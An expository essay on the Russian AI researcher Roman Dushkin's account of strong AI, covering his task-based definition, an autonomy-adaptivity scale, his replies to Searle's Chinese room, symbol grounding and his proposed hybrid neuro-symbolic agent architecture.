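# Roman Dushkin on strong AI: whether it can be built, how, and when

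## Roman Dushkin's work and what he means by strong AI

Roman Viktorovich Dushkin is a Russian developer of AI systems, an author and a university teacher. Since about 2020 he has published a series of papers on strong AI, by which he means a machine that can do any cognitive task a human can. He treats it as an engineering goal with a design, parts and uses.

Almost all the AI built in the twentieth century was weak AI, meaning it could do only particular tasks, such as reading postcodes or playing draughts. English-speaking researchers usually call a system without that limit artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and Dushkin uses "strong AI" and "AGI" interchangeably. However, Kalyaev (2023) noted in *How to measure artificial intelligence?* that "weak" and "strong" AI still had no generally accepted definitions. Philosophers have also used "strong AI" since 1980 for a thesis about minds,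 which has little to do with how many tasks a machine can perform. We therefore need to define strong AI before asking whether Dushkin is right that engineers can build it.

### Career and texts

Dushkin came to strong AI from work on buildings and traffic. In 2019 he was deputy general director of the Moscow company VoisLink, responsible for intelligent transport systems and the "Safe City" hardware and software complex. *Теоретико-множественная модель функционального подхода к интеллектуализации процессов управления зданиями и сооружениями* (Dushkin, 2019), published while he held that post, proposed a set-theoretic model for running buildings. *Mathematical justification for "functional conversion" of technical systems* (Dushkin and Andronov, 2020) continued this work with a model of four procedures that an engineer applies in sequence to turn a building's ordinary control system into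 an intelligent one. By the end of 2020 Dushkin was also director for science and technology at the Artificial Intelligence Agency in Moscow. *Функциональный подход к интеллектуализации объектов на основе комплексотехники* (Mokhov and Dushkin, 2020), which he wrote with Andrei Mokhov, a professor of civil engineering, lists him in that post.

Dushkin has worked at MEPhI, a Moscow university, since 2023. MEPhI's staff profile, *Dushkin Roman V*, lists him as a senior lecturer in the Department of Cybernetics, with courses including functional programming, game theory and numerical methods. RT's *Профессор Душкин* (2026) calls him "Professor Dushkin" in its headline, but the professorship is at the International Research Institute for Management Problems. Petrov (2026), in *Разработчик ИИ-систем*, a report for the news site Vesti, names the same institute. So does *Эксперт связал страх перед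 ИИ с «магическим мышлением»* (2026), from the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, which also introduces him as general director of a firm, "А – Я эксперт". These titles don't contradict each other, but "Professor Dushkin" in a news story doesn't refer to his rank at MEPhI.

The texts that matter most for his view of strong AI, together with his general book on AI, are these:

- 2019: *Искусственный интеллект* ("Artificial Intelligence"), a 280-page book from the Moscow publisher DMK Press.
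- 2020: an article in the *Siberian Journal of Philosophy*, in which Dushkin (2020), in *On J. Searle's "Chinese Room" from the Hybrid Model*, defines understanding and criticises a famous thought experiment against machine understanding.
- 2020: an article on how to recognise a "philosophical zombie", a being that behaves like a person and has no inner experience.
- 2021: a five-page paper, Dushkin and Stepankov (2021), *Hybrid Bionic Cognitive Architecture for Artificial General Intelligence Agents*, from a conference on brain-inspired AI that took place in November 2020. It contains the definition of strong AI discussed below.
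- 2021: a book chapter, Dushkin (2021), *Towards AGI*, with the same proposal under his name alone. The publisher's copyright line has 2022.
- 2023: a chapter on the symbol grounding problem, which is the problem of connecting a system's symbols to what they stand for.

In functional programming, which Dushkin teaches, a program is a set of functions, each a black box that turns inputs into outputs. In the engineering papers, Mokhov and Dushkin apply this idea to machines. They argue that a designer should start from what a system is for and which functions it has to perform, and treat the physical parts only as the substrate that carries out those functions. Dushkin thinks about intelligence in the same way as he thinks about buildings.

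### The definition

Dushkin and Stepankov define strong AI as "a technical solution that can solve arbitrary cognitive tasks available to humans". They add that it can "even surpass the capabilities of human intelligence". They call the first ability human-level artificial intelligence and the second artificial superintelligence.

The "even" is better read as meaning that strong AI must reach the human level and may exceed it. Read strictly, the "and" between the two terms would make superintelligence a requirement, so a machine that only equaled people would not count as strong AI. That is unlikely to be the intention, because the label "human-level" would then not fit any strong AI.

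The two men say little about superintelligence itself, apart from a remark about its uses. They expect strong AI to work on problems that people already face and on those that are still beyond humanity's reach or not yet discovered. So by superintelligence they mean more than doing human work faster. They do not say how far a machine must surpass people, or on how many kinds of problem.

Dushkin uses "strong AI" differently from the American philosopher John Searle, who introduced the term in his 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. Searle meant the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, with real understanding and other mental states. His "weak AI" was the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Both of Searle's terms name views that a person can accept or reject. Dushkin's strong AI is a machine, so the natural questions about it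 are how to build it and what it can do.

Neither sense of strong AI implies the other. Searle could have granted that engineers will one day build everything Dushkin asks for and still have called strong AI false, since he held that running a program never amounts to understanding. A computer that had a dog's mind solely because of its program would prove Searle's opponents right, but it would fall far short of Dushkin's definition, because a dog can't do tasks such as accounting. Dushkin knows the older sense, having written an article against Searle's Chinese room, but in that article he uses the term in the engineering sense when he writes of renewed scientific interest in "Strong Artificial Intelligence (or AGI)".

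### Three machines

Under this definition, a chess program that beats the world champion is clearly weak AI, because it can't draft a letter or plan a journey. A superintelligence must have general ability as well as surpass people. Otherwise a pocket calculator would qualify, since it does arithmetic better than people do.

An agent built on a large language model (LLM) is a harder case. An LLM is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. An LLM agent is a program that lets the model act over many steps, for example by running code or searching the web. Dushkin works with these systems himself, and MEPhI lists a 2026 paper of his that compares lightweight LLM agents with a single large model, GPT-4o, in academic work. Suppose an agent completes some professional tasks to a standard a client would pay for but botches others.

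If "arbitrary" means any task someone might pick, then the agent is not strong AI, because a single task that people can do and it can't is enough to disqualify it. But "weak AI" doesn't describe it well either, because nobody built it for a particular task. The two terms suited a time when every program had one job, and a system that is broad but unreliable falls between them.

The strict reading also excludes every human being, because no one person can do all the cognitive tasks available to humans, which include proving theorems, reading X-rays and translating from Hungarian. If the standard is a single ordinary adult, an agent might surpass it and still fail at plenty of professional work. If the standard is everything that any human can do, no individual has ever met it, and "human-level" is a misleading label. Dushkin and Stepankov don't choose between these standards in their definition.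 The choice could move the arrival of strong AI by years, so anyone comparing forecasts has to make it first.

The definition also includes no standard for success. People make mistakes in contracts and diagnoses, so a machine that errs now and then has surely not failed, though too many errors would count as failure. Time and money matter too, and it is uncertain whether a task is solved if the machine needs a thousand attempts and a person to pick out the good one. The boundary of "cognitive" is also blurred. Finding a fault in an engine takes thought, but it also takes hands and ears, so it is unclear whether a system without a body could be strong AI.

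Dushkin's definition also has a more basic logical problem. People keep inventing new tasks, so the set of tasks they can do has no end. No finite series of successes can therefore prove that a machine is strong AI, although a single clear failure can refute the claim. In practice, testers can only sample the tasks, so somebody has to fix a list, a standard and a budget, and for any system near the boundary that choice will determine the verdict. Any definition of AGI by tasks has the same problem, but it makes Dushkin's definition much more useful for guiding engineers than for deciding whether they have built strong AI.

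Finally, a hypothetical system could do every task a human can do but have no experiences, such as the pain of a toothache. It would fully qualify as strong AI under Dushkin's definition, which does not require experience. Searle would not count it as strong AI, because it has no mind.

Strong AI in this sense might still require experience. People can say truthfully what their own toothache feels like, and if that counts as a cognitive task available to humans, a machine without experience can't do it. An engineer would presumably reply that a good description is enough, or drop the task from the list.

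Another reply is to define consciousness by function as well. It appears in *Теоретические основы функционального подхода к управлению интеллектуальными объектами*, an undated, unsigned dissertation chapter on intelligent buildings whose author cites Dushkin's papers as his own. He borrows the neurophysiologist E. R. John's definition of consciousness as a process that merges information from many senses into a single picture of the system and its surroundings, combines that picture with memories and needs, and so produces emotional reactions and behaviour that help the organism adapt. He writes that a control system that also monitors its own states could count as a reasoning being once it passes a certain threshold of complexity, but he gives no value for that threshold.

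Anyone who accepts this will find the third machine hard to imagine. It is conscious by definition if it works through such a process, though if it works in some other way, it may be strong AI without being conscious. But people who use "experience" to mean how things feel from the inside will object that John's definition describes what consciousness does and leaves out the feeling.

### A scale for ordinary machines

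Under this definition, a system either is strong AI or is not, but Dushkin has used a graded measure for the machines that engineers install. In 2019 he published a methodology for assessing the intelligence of technical systems with Mokhov, Andronov and Maltsev. He also published a solo article that year with a simple two-axis scale, which he and Mokhov took up in 2020.

The axes are autonomy and adaptivity. A system is autonomous to the extent that it makes its own decisions within its field of competence, and adaptive to the extent that it copes with constant change in its surroundings. Each axis runs from 0 to 1, so every system has a place in a square. At (0; 0) sits a machine with neither property, at (1; 1) one that has both completely. All systems at the same point count as equally intelligent. Mokhov and Dushkin place four examples, one in each quarter of the square:

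| System | Adaptivity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic plotter that draws technical plans | low | none |
| Highly automated vehicle | high | low |
| Dynamic expert system | low | high |
| Intelligent teaching assistant | high | high |

The vehicle, for example, gets a high mark for adaptivity because when it enters a place that was not in its training, it builds a model of the space as it goes and drives on successfully. Mokhov and Dushkin give it a low mark for autonomy, although it may be steering and braking without a driver's help, because its only function is to carry a passenger or a load from one point to another.

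That is an odd use of "autonomy", and they don't use it consistently. The expert system is also confined to one problem area, yet it gets a high mark because it prepares decisions by itself and can explain them. Its mark would drop if both machines were judged by range of functions, and the vehicle's would rise if both were judged by independent decisions. The numbers at the corners of the square make the method look more precise than it is, since the worked examples use only words such as "high" and "low". Kalyaev later proposed a quantitative measure of the "power" of AI for comparing intelligent computer systems, and the scale would need a measure of that kind.

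The scale is useful for planning improvements. Dushkin calls the move towards (1; 1) "intellectualisation". The expert system needs more adaptivity and the vehicle more autonomy, so each has a direct path. The plotter has three routes, since it can gain adaptivity first, autonomy first, or both together along the diagonal. *Теоретические основы функционального подхода к управлению интеллектуальными объектами* describes the diagonal route as practically impossible by the functional approach alone, because the functions of different subsystems interfere with each other and engineers have to resolve the conflicts gradually.

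Reaching the corner at (1; 1) wouldn't necessarily make a system strong AI, and Mokhov and Dushkin don't say that it would. Their best-rated example, the teaching assistant, plans lessons, answers students' routine questions and checks their work. It learns all the time and chooses its own way of dealing with each student. It could keep improving at all of this until it reached the corner and still be unable to read an X-ray, which would leave it weak AI.

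## Whether a machine can understand

Dushkin thinks weak AI stays weak because it doesn't understand what it is doing. In *Semantic Supervised Training for General Artificial Cognitive Agents* (2021), Dushkin and Stepankov give the bee as an example. A bee's neurons let it recognise flowers with nectar, but the bee doesn't understand what it is doing or why, at least in the human sense. They think a system without a grasp of general meaning can only solve isolated problems. So on their account, strong AI can be built only if a machine can understand.

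### The Chinese room

Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that running a program can't produce understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters the rules prescribe and passes them back. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a Chinese speaker, yet he has no idea what the conversation is about. A computer running the same rules does nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

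The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), explains the result by tracing the meaning to the people outside the room. They understand the characters as readers understand the words in a printed book, but neither the room nor the book has any meaning of its own. Harnad agrees with Searle that thinking can't consist only of handling symbols by their shape.

Searle denied only that a program alone could produce understanding, which is a narrower claim than people often take him to be making. He regarded the brain as a machine that understands, and he allowed that people might one day build another machine with the same causal powers. Dushkin wants to build a whole agent with senses and a memory, so he could accept Searle's conclusion and still pursue his project. However, his 2020 article criticises the thought experiment itself.

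### Dushkin's definition of understanding

Dushkin builds his definition from neurophysiology, information theory and cybernetics, which is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He then sketches an abstract cognitive agent that could be living or artificial, and claims that anything with this architecture can understand in the sense he has defined. With the wording that Dushkin and Stepankov gave the definition in 2021, the case runs as follows:

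1. An agent understands its situation when it focuses on a set of stimuli and associative links activate all the relevant units of its knowledge.
2. Whether this happens depends on how the agent's parts work together, and the material they are made of doesn't matter.
3. Engineers can build such an agent by combining neural networks with symbolic methods.
4. Therefore an artificial agent can understand.

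The definition fits ordinary cases fairly well. Someone who smells smoke in a kitchen and immediately thinks of the toaster, the sleeping children and the back door has understood the situation better than someone who only identifies the smell. The idea of activity spreading between linked units reflects neurophysiology, and the idea of an agent that senses and acts reflects cybernetics. The 2021 wording makes no visible use of information theory and gives no measure of how much an agent understands.

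This causes a problem in the case of the bee. If a flower activates everything the bee knows about nectar and the way home, the bee satisfies the definition, because all its relevant knowledge is active, even though there is very little of it. Dushkin and Stepankov say that training must create a large set of links, but they don't say how large.

"Relevant" is the hardest word in the definition. People rarely recall everything they know that bears on a situation, so a strict reading would deny understanding to nearly everyone. Picking the few relevant facts out of millions is also a large part of what an intelligent system has to do, and the definition doesn't explain how to build a system that can do it. Dushkin and Stepankov concede that AI had not solved how to process context or use common sense, though they were impressed by GPT-3, an early large language model.

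Searle would reject the second premise. He compared a computer simulation of the mind with a simulation of a storm, which doesn't make anyone wet. Dushkin's side can reasonably answer that simulating some processes actually carries them out, as when a simulated calculator adds. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like a storm or addition, and the definition assumes that it is like addition.

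### Searle's likely replies

Searle never specifies what is in the rulebook. If it is a long list of questions with an answer for each, it has no associative links, and Dushkin can agree that nothing in the room understands Chinese. But Searle could replace the list with Dushkin's design. Dushkin, Lelekova and colleagues (2022) describe a memory in which each element has a level of excitation and each link has a weight between 0 and 1. With enough paper and time, a person could update these numbers by hand. The right elements would become active and the right characters would come out, but the person would still not know that the conversation was about slugs.

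Dushkin could reply that the whole system of person, rules and paper understands Chinese, since his definition applies to agents and the person is only part of the agent. Searle answered this kind of reply in 1980 by supposing that the person memorises all the rules and works outdoors. The person then contains the whole system but, Searle argued, still doesn't understand Chinese.

Searle would probably object that Dushkin has changed the subject. Searle asked whether the machine grasps the meaning of Chinese as he grasps the meaning of English, and a new definition of "understanding" doesn't answer that. The objection is strong but not decisive, because scientists sometimes discover what a familiar thing consists of, as they did with heat, and then define it accordingly. To claim the same for understanding, Dushkin would need evidence that understanding in people consists of the activation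 of linked knowledge, not just that the two occur together. Until someone provides that evidence, his definition is a hypothesis and Searle's question remains open.

Whether a machine truly understands matters less for the engineering goal. Dushkin defines strong AI by the tasks it can do, so he needs only the kind of understanding that affects performance. If activating relevant knowledge lets a machine cope with unfamiliar situations, that is enough for his purpose, whether or not Searle would call it understanding.

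Another way to answer Searle is to give the machine access to the world outside the room. Sepetyi's *Can the Chinese robot think?* discusses a version from Vadim Vasilyev, who argues that we may credit the room with an understanding mind once it has devices for gathering data from outside. This is close to Dushkin's position, because his agent has to understand sensory input as well as text.

Searle answered the robot argument in two ways. He pointed out that anyone who asks for cameras and motors has already admitted that a program isn't enough. He also imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's arms, but he doesn't know this and sees only more symbols.

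Dushkin can accept the first answer, since he never needed a bare program to understand. The second is harder for him. He can say that the person inside no longer does everything the machine does, because the camera turns light into signals and no rulebook does that. But a neural network running on a computer is also a program, so the person could calculate its output by hand from the camera's numbers. Only the sensors and motors would then be outside the rulebook. Dushkin would have to show why the machine understands with these parts but not without them, when a blind person who can't move still understands.

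### Philosophical zombies

A machine might do all of this and still have no experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a philosophical zombie as a being physically identical to us but without conscious experience. Few if any philosophers think zombies exist, but they argue over whether zombies are possible, because if they are, consciousness is something beyond the physical facts.

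In an article in the first 2020 issue of *Philosophical Thought*, Dushkin looks for working criteria of agency in AI systems, meaning the standing that separates an intelligent being from an object. He proposes a procedure for identifying a philosophical zombie and discusses the procedure's limits. He also asks whether artificial agents would have qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the look of red. He thinks the procedure clarifies parts of the "hard problem" of explaining why brain activity comes with any experience at all, but he doesn't claim that it solves the problem.

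No procedure can identify a zombie in the encyclopedia's sense, because it has the same brain as its conscious twin and every questionnaire and brain scan gives the same result for both. Dushkin's procedure could work only on something that behaves like a person but differs inside, as an AI system would. Even then, the examiner must already know which internal processes go with experience, and in humans that knowledge depends on people's reports of what they feel. A machine that has learned from human writing could produce such reports whether or not it felt anything.

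Under Dushkin's definition of understanding, the zombie understands Chinese, English and everything else its twin does, because its brain activates exactly the same knowledge. People who think understanding includes some experience of meaning will take this as proof that the definition leaves something out. For Dushkin the result is convenient, because his engineers can aim at understanding without first settling whether their machine feels anything.

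### How a word gets its meaning

Harnad turned Searle's difficulty into a problem that engineers could work on. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Codebreakers can decipher ancient scripts, but they already have a language and know the world. A machine that starts with only symbols faces the same difficulty as the learner, which is known as the symbol grounding problem.

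Harnad's own answer begins with the senses. To tell two horses apart, a system needs something like a copy of the shapes that horses cast on the retina. To recognise a horse as a horse, it needs a filter that keeps only the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else it might confuse them with. The word "horse" then attaches to this category. Once some words have meaning in this way, others can get theirs from descriptions, so a learner who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" without seeing one. Harnad warned that plugging a camera into a finished symbol system wouldn't be enough, since the system would still have to pick out the things its symbols refer to.

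The solution that Dushkin and Stepankov published in 2023 also combines perception with symbols. It grounds symbols by building a network of concepts from several senses at once. They call the network "heterarchical" because a concept can belong to many hierarchies and no single one has priority. The formal description from 2022 and the teaching method from 2021 fill in the steps. In the 2021 paper, Dushkin and Stepankov imagine a small child who finds a slug in his grandmother's garden. With a robot in the child's place, the word "slug" would get its meaning like this:

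1. The robot's camera and touch sensor each send a stream of data. A recognition mechanism for each sense isolates a pattern, such as a brown lump on a sorrel stem or a soft surface.
2. An integration centre collects these patterns and creates one abstract symbol for them. Dushkin and colleagues write the symbol as s = ⟨UID, R⟩, where UID is a unique identifier and R is the set of sensory patterns attached to it. R has a separate subset for each sense.
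3. The robot asks what the thing is, and a teacher says "slug". The robot can now connect the word with the symbol.
4. The robot compares the new symbol with what it already knows and adds links to "brown", "soft" and "lives on sorrel".
5. It looks for gaps among the links and asks more questions. The teacher says that a slug is a kind of snail, which puts it among living things, and that it is safe to touch.
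6. When the robot next sees a slug, excitation spreads from the symbol to the linked concepts, and the robot can use them to decide what to do.

The sixth step is what Dushkin defines as understanding, but the 2022 paper leaves it unfinished. The paper includes levels of excitation and weights in the memory but leaves the procedures that use them to later articles. Both papers are theoretical, so they provide no evidence that a robot taught this way would respond sensibly to a slug.

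Still, the design deals with the dictionary problem for words such as "slug", because the chain of definitions ends in R, which contains patterns from the robot's own senses. Abstract words are harder. "Debt" has no characteristic look or feel, so its meaning would have to come entirely from links to other concepts, and a designer would have to check that those links lead back to something the robot has perceived.

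### Meaning from outside

The philosophers Taddeo and Floridi, in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, apply a stricter test, which they call the zero semantic commitment condition. A valid solution may not give the agent meanings in advance (innatism) or load them from a source that already understands (externalism). The agent may have sensors, algorithms and education, as long as none of these already contains meaning. They had examined eight earlier proposals, all relying on the agent's senses and movements, and found that every one broke the condition.

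Dushkin's design breaks it too, on both counts. His agent learns from a teacher who knows what slugs are. It can also take its general knowledge from a ready-made store such as Cyc, a large database of common-sense facts. Other meanings are in the program from the start:

| What people supply | Example | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's answers | A slug is a kind of snail | Externalism |
| A ready-made store of knowledge | Facts about animals from Cyc | Externalism |
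| Types of link written into the code | What "is a kind of" means | Innatism |
| A fixed list of roles in events | Subject, object, cause, purpose | Innatism |

Dushkin and colleagues partly avoid the problem by dividing a concept's properties into two sets. The meaning of the first set is "directly embedded in the code". Properties in the second set start as strings of characters that mean nothing to the agent, and they acquire meaning only as the memory connects them with the senses. The second set comes close to what Taddeo and Floridi want, but the design still falls short of their standard because it includes the first set. By that standard, the 2022 paper's claim that the agent "solves the problem of symbol binding" is too strong.

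The standard may be too strict for Dushkin's purpose, though. Children also learn what slugs are from grandmothers who already know, and nobody concludes that the children don't understand the word. Taddeo and Floridi want to explain how meaning could arise where there was none before, so starting with a competent teacher would assume what they are trying to explain. An engineer can start with a teacher, provided that the agent ends up able to use and correct what it has learned. Cyc is a more doubtful source than a teacher, because a robot that imported a million facts about animals without encountering any would face the problem Harnad illustrates with his dictionary, in which symbols are defined only by other symbols.

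Taddeo and Floridi's own solution shows how restrictive their condition is. They describe a robot, FOTOC, which moves around a laboratory with a light sensor on each side. Turning left puts the robot into one internal state, and entering a dark area puts it into another. A second part of the machine monitors these states and attaches symbols to them, so a symbol's first meaning is a state of the robot. Nobody has to tell FOTOC what anything means, but its first vocabulary covers little more than turning, light and dark. Dushkin's robot could learn about slugs in an afternoon because it can rely on what somebody else already knows about them. Taddeo and Floridi expect richer meanings to develop later, as populations of robots like FOTOC evolve and communicate.

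## The hybrid design he proposes

Dushkin wants engineers to build strong AI by combining neural networks, which learn from data, with symbolic methods, which reason over explicit knowledge. He argued for this in *Why the Future is with Hybrid AI Systems*, his response to the American psychologist Gary Marcus's critique of deep learning (training neural networks that have many layers).

### The answer to Marcus

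In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) acknowledged considerable progress in speech recognition, image recognition and game playing, but he raised ten concerns and suggested that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI. Dushkin found the critique's tone pessimistic and thought Marcus was judging results that might be only intermediate.

They agree about the way forward, however. In *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), Marcus argued that building AI would take both deep learning and symbol manipulation. Dushkin's later papers also repeat at least two of Marcus's complaints, that neural networks are opaque and that their learning transfers poorly to new problems. On the first, Dushkin and colleagues wrote in 2022 that people find a network's decisions difficult or almost impossible to interpret. On the second, Dushkin and Stepankov similarly thought that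 modern systems were narrow from the start because their designers had a specific applied problem in mind.

Dushkin had worked on symbolic AI long before he answered Marcus. His article cites a 1999 paper he wrote with Rybina about extracting and representing knowledge that is incomplete, imprecise or uncertain.

### What each method does well

Dushkin calls neural methods "bottom-up" and symbolic methods "top-down". A neural network trained on enough photographs can recognise a stop sign half covered in snow, but it can't explain its answer. A symbolic system can state the rule that vehicles must stop at the sign and show how it applied the rule, but nobody could write a rule for every way that snow can cover a sign. People also have to build the system's knowledge base, which is slow, and the knowledge goes out of date when the world changes.

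*GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering work, describes the same trade-off in terms of reliability. Engineers can verify a symbolic system, but it fails in situations its rules don't cover. A learned system adapts to messy data but doesn't reliably follow hard rules. *GURU* credits Marvin Minsky with arguing in 1991 that capable systems need both approaches. Dushkin and Stepankov oversimplify when they cast Minsky as the champion of the bottom-up camp, since he also co-wrote *Perceptrons*, the best-known early critique of neural networks.

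Hybrid designs are not new. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) lists LIDA, CLARION, Soar and ACT-R as the most famous, and Dushkin and Stepankov say their architecture draws on an analysis of other researchers' work. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the vast majority of members who answered a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also said neural networks alone wouldn't reach human-level intelligence. The survey recorded researchers' expectations and didn't test any design.

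Dushkin and Andronov described their way of joining the two methods in a 2020 conference paper, *The Hybrid Design for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. In Dushkin's later work, neural networks at the lower level turn raw data into symbols, and symbolic methods at the upper level reason over them. For language, deep networks handle the linguistic tasks, a semantic network (a web of linked concepts) stores the knowledge, and an inference program draws conclusions from it.

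### The parts of the agent

Dushkin presented an architecture for strong AI in two papers dated 2021, *Hybrid Bionic Cognitive Architecture* with Stepankov and *Towards AGI* alone. In *Semantic Supervised Training*, from the same year, he and Stepankov take an agent of this kind apart and explain what each component does:

| Part | Job | Suggested method |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Turn signals from the surroundings into data | None given |
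| Centre for integrating the senses | Merges the data into one description of the situation | Neural networks |
| Associative-hierarchical memory | Activates the concepts connected with the situation | Semantic maps |
| Decision-making centre | Lists possible responses and selects the best | Symbolic inference |
| Linguistic processor | Puts the decision into a form other agents understand | Neural networks |
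| Actuators | Carry out the response | None given |

An agent with only one sense may not need the integration centre. Dushkin and Stepankov seriously doubt that such an agent could learn in the way they propose, but suggest that chatbots, which receive only text, might well do so. They leave the question to further research.

The memory draws on two data banks, one for general information about the environment and one for the agent's personal experience. The agent updates both all the time, even while it is dealing with the current situation. Dushkin and colleagues gave this memory a formal structure in 2022:

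AG = ⟨S, C, P, H, L⟩

S is the set of abstract symbols. C, P and H are networks of general knowledge, particular knowledge and personal history, and L is the set of associative links between all of these. The three networks are hypergraphs, meaning a single link can join any number of items. This suits events, which often have more than two participants. The agent stores each event under a predicate, which is roughly a verb, with places for up to nine roles, including subject, object, location, time, cause and tool. The predicate CREATE, for example, has seven. One event can also fill a role in another, so the memory can record that the rain caused the flood that closed the road.

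Dushkin and Stepankov list independent goal-setting among the problems that an architecture for AGI has to solve, but no part of their design sets goals. The decision-making centre chooses the "optimal" response, but a response can be optimal only relative to some goal. Emotion might help, since fear and hunger quickly direct an animal's attention to what matters most. Dushkin and Stepankov mention "emotional simulation" as another possible way to choose a response, but say this is "still to be investigated". The bibliography of *Towards AGI* includes an article about emotional experience in human goal-setting, so Dushkin may have meant emotion to supply the goals.

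### What comes from living organisms

Under the bionic principle, engineers model artificial systems on living organisms. The integration centre does what animals do when they combine sight with sound and touch. Dushkin and colleagues say explicitly that the structure of the memory, in which one active concept excites others, follows bionic principles.

The agent's learning is modeled on how children learn. In the slug example, Dushkin and Stepankov suppose that images of the slug replay in the child's head together with the word, probably during sleep, until long-term memory has consolidated. The new concept joins the child's semantic network only after that. They based this account on introspection and observations of preschoolers, which is a weak basis for copying biology. The symbolic inference machine comes from computer science, and they don't claim that the brain contains one.

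### A robot and a car

The slug is Dushkin and Stepankov's only worked example, and a slug gives an agent plenty of time to think. As an illustration of a more urgent case, suppose a delivery robot is about to cross a road when a car comes round the corner. Its parts would work as follows:

1. The camera registers a dark shape that grows from frame to frame. The microphone picks up an engine getting louder.
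2. The integration centre merges the two streams into one description: a car is approaching from the left. A parked van hides half the car, but the sound makes up for what the camera misses.
3. The memory activates "car", and with it "heavy" and "fast". The bank of personal experience adds a day when a driver failed to stop at this corner.
4. The decision-making centre considers crossing, waiting and reversing. A rule against entering the road in front of a moving vehicle eliminates the first, and the centre chooses to wait.
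5. The linguistic processor composes a warning for a pedestrian nearby, and a separate command block stops the wheels.
6. The data banks keep a record of the event, which the robot can use the next time it reaches this corner.

The memory could store the car's approach as the cause of the robot's stop, so an engineer could look up why the robot stopped. Making decisions easier to explain is the main attraction of the symbolic part, but the robot's perception stays as opaque as before because a neural network handles it. The record starts with the symbol "car", so if the network had mistaken a picture on the side of a bus for a car, the reasoning would still look flawless and the engineer would learn nothing about the error.

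Speed is another concern, because every signal in the cycle that Dushkin and Stepankov describe goes through the memory and the decision-making centre before the agent acts. People pull a hand off a hot stove before they decide to, so a design that borrows from living organisms could reasonably include reflexes.

### What a diagram can show

Dushkin and Stepankov offer the architecture in *Semantic Supervised Training* as a draft for experts to discuss and test. They deliberately keep specific technologies out of the scheme, so the methods in the table are only one way to build it. The 2022 paper adds formulas for the memory but no running program or benchmark. The summaries of *Hybrid Bionic Cognitive Architecture* and *Towards AGI* promise a diagram and possible uses but mention no implementation or experiment.

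A diagram is still useful because it lets several teams work on different parts and exposes omissions, such as the missing source of goals. But it can't show that the parts will work together, or that they will work fast enough for the system to avoid a car. It also makes hard and easy jobs look alike. An engineer can buy a camera, but a general decision-making centre would itself be a large part of strong AI.

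If that centre runs on symbolic inference, somebody has to supply its rules, which is slow work. Dushkin's agent can reduce this work by detecting gaps in its knowledge and asking a teacher. The answers provide concepts and links, but a robot also needs to know how to choose between actions. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties, could provide that. Dushkin and Stepankov include it among the agent's basic methods but develop only the version with a teacher.

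### One large network

The main objection to the design is that a single large network might learn all these functions in training, so engineers would not need to build separate modules such as a memory and a decision-making centre.

Some theoretical work supports the objection by questioning the division between the two kinds of method. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) argues that neural networks are already hybrid symbol systems, not just the numerical half of one. *Computational Concept of the Psyche* (2026) proposes an agent whose model of the world may be symbolic or neural. It draws on Pedro Domingos's "tensor logic", a language that can express both symbolic logic and modern neural networks. But a network that can express a rule won't necessarily learn it in training, so this work shows only that separate modules may be unnecessary.

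Dushkin and Stepankov make a similar concession when they say it doesn't matter that a child's semantic network is encoded in the neural networks of a living brain, because the substrate is irrelevant. If so, neurons alone can do what the symbolic memory does, and it is hard to see why an artificial network couldn't do the same. Dushkin would still have a good practical argument for a hybrid with explicit symbols, though it wouldn't show that strong AI requires one. If a teacher had told the robot something false about slugs, an engineer could find the link and delete it, which is much harder in a trained network.

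*Semantic Supervised Training* comes closest to a reply in its passage about GPT-3. Dushkin and Stepankov thought the problem of understanding remained open despite GPT-3's achievements, partly because modern systems were built for narrow purposes. GPT-3 fits that argument poorly, because it was trained only to predict text yet could translate, answer questions and write simple programs.

In many current hybrid systems, the neural network usually controls when symbolic tools are used. Belle's *Beyond Large Language Models* describes language models that can run Python code or do symbolic mathematics. Dushkin and Stepankov instead suggest putting the symbolic part in control and using networks for perception and speech. The success of language models with tools supports Dushkin's view that the two methods work well together, but it also suggests that he may have put the wrong one in control.

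### Vinnik's argument from the brain

Vinnik, a philosopher at the Financial University in Moscow, reaches a similar conclusion in *On the Possibility of Hybrid Artificial Intelligence* (2022), without citing Dushkin. He understands strong AI as an artificial personality with counterparts of sensation, emotion, judgement, self-awareness and creative thought. He argues against radical connectionism, the view that a self-learning network can produce all of this whatever its internal structure. He says the brain is itself a hybrid, because it contains both fixed algorithmic procedures and mechanisms for learning. He expects an artificial personality to need the same mixture, with some modules that learn and others that follow rules.

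His main evidence is the visual cortex, where lower layers detect lines and angles, higher ones detect shapes such as ovals and triangles, and the highest respond to faces. But this division of labour between layers is compatible with connectionism. Vinnik himself compares it to a multilayer perceptron, which is a neural network, and says that copying it led Kunihiko Fukushima to a successful image-recognition network. Later image networks learned from data to detect edges in their early layers.

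Vinnik also points to the lattices, spirals and tunnels that people see when they press on their closed eyes or take certain drugs. Researchers have traced these patterns to signals in the visual cortex that have a simple mathematical form. He adds the case of Jason Padgett, an American who began to see circles as many-sided polygons after a severe concussion. One hypothesis is that the injury gave him conscious access to an early stage of visual processing. But a single patient can't establish much about brains in general, and regular patterns can come from regular wiring without a separate program of rules.

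Even if Vinnik is right about the brain, he and Dushkin mean different things by "hybrid". A fixed circuit that detects lines is very different from a store of explicit facts with an inference engine. Vinnik comes closer to Dushkin when he says that an artificial personality needs formal systems of knowledge, but he doesn't show that the brain contains them.

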